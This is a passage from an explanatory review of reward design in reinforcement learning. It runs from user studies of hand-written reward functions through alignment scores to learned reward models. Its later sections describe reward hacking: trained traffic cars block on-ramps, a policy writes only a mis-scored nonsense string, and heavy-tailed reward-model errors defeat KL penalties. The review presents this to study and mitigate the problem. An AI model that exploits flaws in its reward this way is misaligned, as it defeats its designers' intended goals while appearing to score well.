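Of the 30 functions, 25 (83 per cent) were valid when food and water were close together, but only 14 (47 per cent) were valid when they were at opposite corners. On the 4 by 4 grid, these distances are three and nine steps. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 by 6 grid, where the distances are five and 16 steps, and only four of them wrote a function that was valid at opposite corners.

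Each training run used one layout, picked at random from 12. Someone who watched an agent learn to eat nearby food therefore got no evidence about how well the same reward function would work when the food was far away. Booth and colleagues see functions that are valid in some layouts but not others as support for inverse reward design.

The test used each participant's own discount factor, so the four numbers may not explain every failure. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.2 per cent of its value.

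### Ranking states instead of trajectories

Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by ranking the four states from best to worst. P25 said that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and that being both was worst. This ranking is sensible, since an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. The numbers 1.0, 0.3, −0.35 and −1.0 follow the ranking, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever.

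You can see why by adding up the rewards for one round trip to the food. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent has just drunk. Each step earns the reward for the state it ends in, a drink always leaves the agent not thirsty, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that thirst never returns on the way out, which is the best case for the trip. At the food, thirst returns after ten meals on average.

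| Part of the trip | Steps | State | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | Only hungry | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat | 9 | Neither | 9 × 1.0 = 9 |
| Eat once more as thirst returns | 1 | Only thirsty | −0.35 |
| Walk back to the water | 9 | Hungry and thirsty | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | Only hungry | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | | 2.65 |

An agent that stays at the water and drinks for the same 29 steps earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. Over a full run of 200 steps, drinking earns 60 points and travelling back and forth earns about 18. The real gap is wider, because the agent would become thirsty again before reaching the food on 61 per cent of its trips.

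P25 compared the states correctly, but a ranking of states doesn't show how long each policy spends in each one. To spend nine steps in the best state, the agent also has to spend nine in the worst, whereas by drinking it can stay in the second-best state indefinitely.

A pairwise check of the two trajectories does contain that information. Let a, b, c and d be the four rewards in the order of the list. The features are the numbers of steps spent in each state, so the trip beats drinking if

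9a − 19b + c + 9d > 0.

P25's ranking requires only that d > b > c > a, and rewards in that order can pass or fail this check. The rewards (−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0) order the states as P25's do and pass easily. The next table gives the margin by which the trip beats drinking for several reward functions. With the food three steps away, the condition becomes 3a − 13b + c + 9d > 0.

| Reward function | Margin with food 3 steps away | Margin with food 9 steps away |
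|---|---|---|
| P25: (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0) | 1.75 | −6.05 |
| Same ranking as P25: (−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0) | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| P23: (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 2.85 | −0.45 |
| Best in an earlier study: (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5) | 5.48 | 5.24 |
| The goal itself: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 10 | 10 |

P25's margin of 1.75 for nearby food nearly vanishes once the agent can become thirsty again on the way out, and what remains is so small that details of the rules could change the result. P23's function behaves as Booth and colleagues found by value iteration. It is valid when the food is close, but it keeps the agent at the water when the food is at the opposite corner.

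P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. Only 30 per cent of participants ever mentioned that rewards add up over time.

A reward function can also work well even if it ranks the states in an order that looks wrong. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who introduced the task in 2009, searched for the reward function that performed best in a version without a time limit. As the table shows, the function they found gives an agent that is only thirsty twice the reward of one that is neither hungry nor thirsty. P25 would have rejected this function, and so would a designer who checked reward functions by comparing states.

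*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* cites this study as evidence that even experts design by trial and error, and proposes asking people to compare whole trajectories instead. Its method makes up the pairs from scratch. In Hungry Thirsty, one question could be whether 29 steps of drinking are better than a long walk with ten meals, which anyone who knows the goal would answer correctly.

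### Reward functions overfitted to an algorithm

Even if a reward function is valid, meaning that its best policy is the right one, a learning algorithm may not find that policy in the time available. Designers who tune by trial and error see only the trained agent, so they can't easily tell an invalid function from a valid one that their algorithm learns from poorly. The function they choose may also work only with the setup they used for tuning. Knox and colleagues feared this, and Booth and colleagues call it overfitting.

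To look for overfitting, the researchers trained new agents on every reward function each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) with fixed settings. They included the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a function that did significantly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms.

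P20, for example, tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1) but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100). DDQN agents trained on the discarded function averaged about 28 hunger-free steps per 200-step episode, while those trained on the submitted function averaged 0.2.

Dividing P20's submitted rewards by 100 gives (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1), which is close to the discarded function. Both pass the check on the far layout, with margins of 6.1 for the discarded function and 5.75 for the rescaled one, so the size of the numbers is a likely reason for the difference in learning. No pairwise check can detect this kind of rescaling, but rescaling can greatly affect an algorithm that adjusts a neural network in steps whose size depends on the rewards.

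The 68 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. "Significantly better" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, an average of only four per episode. A participant also counted as overfitting if a discarded function did better with just one of the three algorithms, even if the final choice did better with the other two. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46 per cent (11 of 24).

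The study also encouraged people to fit the reward to their algorithm. They submitted the two together, and those with the ten best-performing agents earned a $10 bonus on top of their $40 payment. They earned nothing extra for a reward function that also worked with other algorithms. This incentive is less of an excuse for the invalid functions, because an agent trained on one could end up in a layout where it never ate.

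A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions by combining a few values for each of the four numbers, excluding some combinations that obviously favour staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of expected returns, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

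They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that about 56 per cent of pairs of reward functions fall in the same order in both settings, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

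The discount factor affects both how the agent learns and what return it tries to maximise, so a reward function can be valid at 0.99 and invalid at 0.5. Some disagreement between the rankings at those two values is expected even from a perfect learner. The learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, does not change which policy is best, so the correlation of 0.11 is the clearest sign of overfitting. Some of the disagreement may still be noise, since each score is an average of only ten runs.

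The largest differences remained when the researchers repeated those comparisons 1,000 times. Agents trained on (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about six with 0.99.

Comparing algorithms gave similar results. Booth and colleagues tested 107 participant-written functions that were valid in easy layouts. Of the six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C produced noticeably similar rankings of the functions, with a tau of 0.25. The other five pairs had taus between −0.08 and 0.13. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was (0, 0, 1, 1), the one that simply encodes the goal.

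This also makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If researchers tune a reward function while using one algorithm and then test a second algorithm on the same function, the second may do worse only because nobody tuned the function for it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions. Designers would use one to state the task and measure success, and treat the other as a setting of the learning algorithm that they can tune freely.

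### Later studies

All but one of the 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. Each participant had one hour and worked on only one task. More experienced designers might do better, but their tasks usually require choosing far more than four numbers and have no agreed measure of success.

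Nobody seems to have repeated the validity test with new participants. The closest attempt was by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues (2023), who in *LiveTune* gave seven people the same task and let them change the rewards while the agent was still learning. Only three of the seven met the original study's standard for expertise. The resulting agents were free of hunger for an average of 86.5 steps, compared with 5.1 for the original participants who used the same algorithm. The results suggest that quick feedback helps people train a good agent, though the two groups were in different studies. They don't show that the new participants wrote better reward functions, because the researchers didn't test whether the functions were valid, and an agent can learn from a series of functions even if none would work alone.

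The result on overfitting has some support from other tasks. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) searched automatically for good reward weights and algorithm settings, including on a simulated lunar lander. The best weights and the best settings depended on each other, to varying degrees. Searching for both together matched or beat searching for one at a time.

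In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) report more favourable evidence about people's ability to write rewards. They asked people without AI expertise to specify a given behaviour, either by stating a goal or by assigning rewards. Participants strongly preferred goals but were about as accurate with rewards.

Their tasks were easier because actions had no random effects and a specification had to produce only one target behaviour in one setting, whereas a Hungry Thirsty reward had to work in 12 layouts. Their definition of a correct specification also requires only that the target behaviour be among the best, so a reward of zero everywhere would count as correct, though underspecified. P25's reward function would fail even this test when the food is far away, because it makes drinking strictly better than eating.

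## Scoring a reward function by its agreement with an expert

Comparing whole trajectories would have exposed several of the faulty reward functions in the Hungry Thirsty study. But a designer who checks each revision against dozens of comparisons needs a quick way to tell whether the function has improved. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani and colleagues condense the comparisons into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree.

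### Calculating the score

Like the Kendall's tau that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings, the coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is a variant called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y counts pairs that only the expert ties.

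The delivery robot's reward function has weights of 20 for a parcel, −1 for a minute and −11 for a vase. Suppose an expert has ranked five pairs.

| Expert's preference | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One parcel in 10 minutes over not moving | 10 and 0 | Agree |
| One parcel in 10 minutes over one in 20 | 10 and 0 | Agree |
| One parcel in 20 minutes, no vase broken, over one in 10 with a vase broken | 0 and −1 | Agree |
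| One parcel in 20 minutes over not moving | 0 and 0 | Tie |
| One parcel in 10 minutes, no vase broken, over two in 15 with a vase broken | 10 and 14 | Disagree |

Here P = 3, Q = 1, X = 1 and Y = 0, so the score is 2/√(5 × 4), or 0.45. Changing the vase weight to −200 corrects the disagreement and raises the score to 0.89. Raising the parcel weight to 21 then breaks the tie and brings the score to 1. But with the parcel weight at 21, every vase weight below −16 also scores 1, so a perfect score shows only that the function belongs to the consistent set.

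The score also weights every pair equally. The 2025 paper applies it to Knox's driving example, in which the reward function ranks a trip with a 10 per cent chance of a crash above parking. The reward function gets only that pair wrong out of six, so it scores 0.67. The example uses a crash return of −50, but any value between −90 and 0 would give the same score.

To find out how many trajectories the expert has to rank, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty on small samples of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. The average Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was 0.83 with samples of 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. A tau of 0.83 means that about nine in ten pairs of reward functions are in the same order in both sets. But all the trajectories came from one layout, and many of the functions in the earlier study failed only when the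 layout changed.

### Choosing between ready-made rewards

Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Everyone could see a ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers had made by counting steps without hunger. Participants chose the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent of the time with it, which the paper reports as a 41 per cent improvement. They also rated the task as less work with the score. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised their accuracy only to 95 per cent.

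The choices were fairly easy for a score to get right. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function avoided hunger for fewer than two of the 200 steps, while those trained on the better one avoided it for about 30 to 52. The study shows that the score helps people reject a function that hardly works, but not that it can distinguish between two decent ones.

### Setting eight weights for a lunar lander

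In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues gave 11 practitioners the harder task of writing a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. The function had eight weights, for features such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers acted as the expert and labelled 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, chosen at random.

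Everyone could see the returns that their weights gave to each clip, and six people also saw the alignment score. The researchers trained agents on each person's final function and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The average was 63 per cent for people who saw the score and 20 per cent for those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny, and the 20 per cent came entirely from one person's function.

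| Saw the score? | Final score | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

People who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 49.6 times for the others. Their final functions had an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.52.

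Most of the functions that passed 15 checks either landed almost every time or never did, so their average success rate of 63 per cent describes hardly any of them. No function matched all of the expert's preferences. If there were no ties, even the best score, 0.81, means disagreeing with the expert on about one pair in ten. The published scores probably cover all 148 pairs, because several differ by much less than 0.13, which is about how far one changed answer would move a score based on only 15 pairs.

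Scores between 0.6 and 0.75 did not reliably predict whether the lander would land. It never landed with the function that scored 0.68, but always landed with a similar one that scored 0.62. Both functions gave 10 points for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, 1 for leg contact and −1 for distance. The function that scored 0.68 also subtracted 0.1 points for each engine at every step it fired. Firing both engines for 100 steps would lose 20 points, as much as the difference between landing and crashing. This may explain the failure, although the two functions also had different weights for speed and tilt.

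### Learning the weights from the score

After watching people make dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues tried having a computer find the weights with the highest score. Standard training methods can't do this directly, because the score stays the same until some pair changes order and then jumps. Their solution, Soft-TAC, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. It maximises the average over all pairs of

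y · tanh(α · ΔG),

where y is 1 if the expert prefers the first trajectory and −1 if the expert prefers the second, ΔG is the first return minus the second, and α sets how sharp the curve is. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, the average approaches the original score, provided there are no ties.

They prove that if the labels contain no errors and at least one function of the chosen form satisfies every comparison, the best solutions in this limit are exactly the reward functions that do so. Soft-TAC therefore searches for these functions but gives no reason to prefer one over another.

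Soft-TAC differs from the usual method, which fits the Bradley–Terry model, mainly in how it treats pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong. The Bradley–Terry penalty for a wrong pair keeps growing with the gap in returns, so one mislabelled pair can hold back a weight that all the others would raise. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, so a wrong pair with a large enough gap has almost no effect on training. This protects against bad labels, but it can also cancel the effect of correct ones. If one comparison in a hundred involves a broken vase and the current weights get it badly wrong, training with Soft-TAC may not correct them.

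With all 148 labelled pairs from Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Bradley–Terry. With only five training runs each, the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained on the simulation's standard reward, which uses the same eight features, landed every time. A good set of weights therefore existed, but neither method reliably found it, even with nearly ten times as many comparisons as the participants saw.

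The researchers also tested Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They labelled 1,429 pairs of solo drives by lap time and learned only the weight for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight from its default of 1 to about 7, while Bradley–Terry lowered it to about 0.5. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 270.0 seconds a lap, compared with 277.5 for Bradley–Terry and 275.7 for the default.

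In races against other cars, they used 118 comparisons to learn the weights for overtaking and collisions. When the preferred drives were aggressive, both methods reduced the collision penalty to about zero. Soft-TAC gave overtaking a larger weight, and its cars collided and left the track more often. When the preferred drives were timid, its cars collided and left the track less often than cars trained with the other rewards. These results come from three training runs per method, and the researchers chose in advance which one or two weights to learn.

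### Can comparisons separate good rewards from mediocre ones?

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that binary comparisons can't reliably distinguish a good reward function from a moderately good one. They tested the alignment score on a simulated running robot and on a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In each task they added a small or large bonus for an unrelated second goal, such as visiting a particular cell.

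The proposed alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, builds a longer ranking from the same comparisons. It assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert and the rejected ones from a worse policy. A program first learns to imitate the rejected trajectories, then moves towards the expert's behaviour in steps, producing a series of policies that should each be better than the last. The candidate reward function ranks these policies by return, and the coefficient measures how closely this ranking matches the expected order.

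| Reward function | Trajectory score, both tasks | Policy score, grid world | Policy score, running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The trajectory score failed here, more likely because of which pairs were chosen than because it relied on pairs. Every comparison was between a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, with five trajectories from each for every grid world and 50 from each for the running robot. None was designed to test the second goal. Comparing a trajectory that went straight to the goal with one that detoured for the bonus could have exposed the fault. The longer ranking doesn't contain a different kind of information, since you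 can write any ranking of five policies as ten pairwise comparisons.

The original score does separate reward functions when the trajectories are more varied. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared five learning methods using trajectories collected during training, and the methods' scores on a simulated walking task ranged from 0.26 to 0.72. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* calls the score a strong measure when the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough.

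The policy score generates some of that variety automatically, but it requires running each policy in the environment and having a good estimate of the expert's behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is reassuring only about situations the original trajectories cover.

### Replacing the reward with tests

A designer may find it easier to describe an acceptable trajectory than to rank many pairs. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2025) have the designer write pass-fail tests, which set requirements, and indicative tests, which measure progress. For a simulated two-legged runner, the pass-fail tests require the torso to stay upright and at least 1.2 metres high at every step, and the average speed to be at least 8 metres per second. The indicative tests count the steps on which the torso is upright or high enough and measure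 the average speed.

A program uses the tests to compare two trajectories in a fixed order:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass the same number, the program goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, and the first one that only one trajectory passes decides.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one that past training has improved least.

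A neural network then uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn from these comparisons how to predict a return. A second network divides that return into rewards for individual steps. The method still trains on a reward function, but the designer writes the tests and the program produces the comparisons.

Yu and colleagues prove that if a return function always ranks trajectories by how close they are to passing every test, a standard kind of training leaves the policy at least as close to passing them all as it was before. Their program can't measure this closeness, because the passing trajectories aren't known in advance. It uses the four rules as a substitute, and the theorem doesn't show that these rules rank trajectories correctly.

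On the running task, agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward ran with their torsos at an average height of 1.12 metres, below the target. Agents trained with the two versions of the test-driven method reached 1.26 and 1.30 metres. All three groups missed the speed target, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 metres per second. Across the benchmark, agents trained with the test-driven method generally matched or beat those trained on the hand-written rewards, although they learned more slowly at first.

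The designer no longer chooses weights, but trade-offs remain whenever an agent can't pass every test. When Yu and colleagues required the runner's torso to be closer to vertical, the runner slowed from 7.3 to 5.6 metres per second. Under these rules, the designer also can't give one test absolute priority. If the delivery robot had one test for vases and two for deliveries, a run that broke a vase but passed both delivery tests would beat a run that passed only the vase test.

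### Screening reward functions written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code much faster than anyone can train agents on them, so several systems now use trajectory comparisons to screen the code before training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses these comparisons to avoid training an agent every time the model revises its code. *PROF* (2025) ranks candidate reward functions by preference and then refines the best one.

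*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to screen reward functions. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions from a short description of fast, sporting driving. The system kept the five that agreed best with preferences from earlier rounds and trained a car on each. GPT-4.1 compared the five cars in pairs, and a person commented on the winner before the next round.

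In ten runs of this four-round process, all ten final cars stayed within limits on contact with other cars and time off the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level system whose reward function experts designed. When the language model wrote only one function per round, eight of ten cars stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy.

The screening probably contributed little to the improvement. Each round added only ten preferences, so the filter had none to use in the first round and 30 in the last. When Ma and colleagues tested the filter on preferences pooled from all the runs, it needed about 100 before its predictions of which function would train the better car were clearly better than chance. The improvement more likely came from training several cars and choosing the best.

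Even close agreement on sample trajectories didn't guarantee similar driving. Ma and colleagues took two reward functions that had produced cars that drove poorly, and adjusted the functions' weights until their rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of the best function the language model had written. They then trained new cars on the adjusted functions. In one case the car finished higher than before but collided with other cars more often.

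## Reward models trained on thousands of comparisons

In the earlier cases, a designer usually wrote the reward function and then used comparisons to check or adjust it. Developers of language models often learn the function from thousands of comparisons instead. They train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the preferred outcome the higher score, usually by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. They then train a policy to maximise that score.

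Thousands of comparisons should rule out far more reward functions than three or fifteen can. But a neural network can represent far more functions than a short list of weights can, and the comparisons still cover only some kinds of behaviour.

### Rewards that can't train a second policy

Early experiments on this problem used simulated control tasks, in which a program learns the reward and the policy together. The program lets the current policy act, collects comparisons between clips of its behaviour, updates the reward model, trains the policy further and repeats. If the policy ends up behaving well, it's natural to conclude that the reward model is right.

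In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested that conclusion by freezing the finished reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, labeled using the true reward. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new policies on each.

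They varied how long the first policy trained alongside the reward model, from 1 million steps to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

They suspect that the program's choice of clips to compare is the cause. After 8 million steps of practice, a policy spends most of its time running well, so nearly all its clips come from good runs. A new policy starts out moving at random, and the reward model was trained on little of the behaviour between random movement and running. Another 2,000 comparisons between good runs would probably not have helped. The goal was not complicated either, since the true reward is essentially a weighted sum of speed and effort.

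A second task shows the failure more directly. A 20 by 20 grid has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a gap two cells wide, and the policy earns its reward by staying inside. The first policy rarely leaves the inside room, so 2,500 comparisons contain little information about the outside one. The neural network still scores the outside cells, and occasionally it scores one of them higher than any inside cell. A new policy optimised for the learned reward may then head for that cell.

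With a single network, some new policies did much better than the first policy and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks trained on resampled data, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The five networks tend to make different mistakes about the outside room, so averaging lowers the rewards that are wrongly high. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work as well on larger problems. In a simpler 10 by 10 grid, longer practice didn't harm the new policies.

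### One mistake at the top of the scale

A reward model can score almost every answer correctly and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose half of a language model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. One answer in 10,000 is a particular string of nonsense, which also has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives this string a 2 and scores every other answer correctly.

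About one random pair in 5,000 contains the nonsense, so the reward model orders at least 99.98 per cent of pairs correctly. A developer who collects 2,000 random pairs has a 67 per cent chance of getting none that contain it. But a policy that maximises the score writes only the nonsense, and its average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a theorem about when a proxy like this is safe to optimise. They start from a base policy, such as the language model before this round of training, and measure the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. In the example, r is 0.9992. For any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

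true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by finding how many times as likely each output is under the new policy as under the base policy, averaging these ratios over the new policy's outputs, and subtracting one.

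| New policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a good answer | 1 | 1.0 | At least 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Always writes the nonsense | 9,999 | 3.0 | At least −1.0 | −1.0 |

The reward model is the same in both rows. It is reliable for a policy that gives good answers twice as often as the base policy, but not for one that writes nonsense 10,000 times as often. Testing it on the base policy's answers would give the same high correlation whichever policy the developer then trained.

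Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies on flawed proxies in five settings. In one, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is for a short total commute, and the proxy is for a high average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

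The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
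| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and every one led to reward hacking without the penalty. The last column somewhat overstates how well the penalty would work in practice, because it uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. The penalty also limits how much a policy can improve. For comparison, training on the true reward in the pandemic simulation reached −2.65.

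*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by training a policy against a pessimistic estimate of its true gain, calculated over all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy.

Developers of language models usually penalise a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows more slowly when a policy makes a rare answer common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

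If a policy produces one answer with frequency α instead of the base policy's q, its KL divergence from the base policy is roughly α · ln(α/q). Suppose the base policy produces an answer with a false score of 1,000 once in a million times, and the new policy produces it once in a thousand times. This raises the average score by about one point with a divergence of only about 0.007, but the other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before. If false scores of t occur once in t² answers, a policy can gain the same point with less divergence by producing answers with larger t. If their frequency instead falls exponentially with t, the same gain requires a divergence of about 1, however large t is.

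Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for errors without heavy tails. If such errors are independent of an answer's true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value as far as you like. In the two open reward models they examined, scores looked light-tailed for ordinary answers. A computer search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text the language model would almost never write. This suggests that the worst case didn't apply to those two models. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value, as the theorem requires.

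### Measuring accuracy

Developers mostly judge a reward model for language by its accuracy on new comparisons. Each test item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model gets one point if it scores the chosen answer higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, and its accuracy is the average. When there are no ties, this accuracy is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on a different scale.

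Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ in accuracy when the test changes. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs that start from the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a small layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much its probability under the language model has risen since training began.

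Both designs were trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked answers, using six language models. The implicit design was usually less accurate when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, because it relies more on the particular words in an answer. It did as well or better on mathematics and code. The training comparisons did not determine how to score unfamiliar wording, so the scores depended on a small difference in design.

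Pukdee and colleagues also identify two properties of comparisons that determine how efficiently a reward model learns. The first is the margin, the difference between the true scores of two answers. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly if its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the difference itself.

The second property is connectivity, which describes how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Each pair of candidate reward functions has a ratio, which is their disagreement on the training comparisons divided by their disagreement on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. If the test included spilled water, connectivity would be zero for the delivery robot's checks, and no number of such comparisons would give any guarantee.

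Pukdee and colleagues measured both properties on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback answers.

| Training comparisons | Average margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
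| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight percentage points across datasets with the same number of comparisons. The first two datasets have low connectivity, probably because they focus on safety while the test questions are more general. Four datasets are too few to establish a firm relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite its lower connectivity. In experiments on synthetic data, low connectivity reliably predicted low accuracy, but accuracy was sometimes low even when connectivity was high.

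### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model with perfect accuracy may still not be useful for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and accuracy measures only the order.

Training usually works by policy gradient, which makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. In the simplest kind of policy, the update to an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose a policy writes good, fair and poor answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

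| Answer | Frequency | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 0.99 | −0.1 |
| Poor | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly, and model B gets one wrong. But the average score under A is 0.99, so the push toward the good answer is 0.01/3. Under B the average is 0.3 and the push is 0.7/3, which is 70 times as strong. The push under A is weak because nearly all of A's score range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy rarely writes gibberish.

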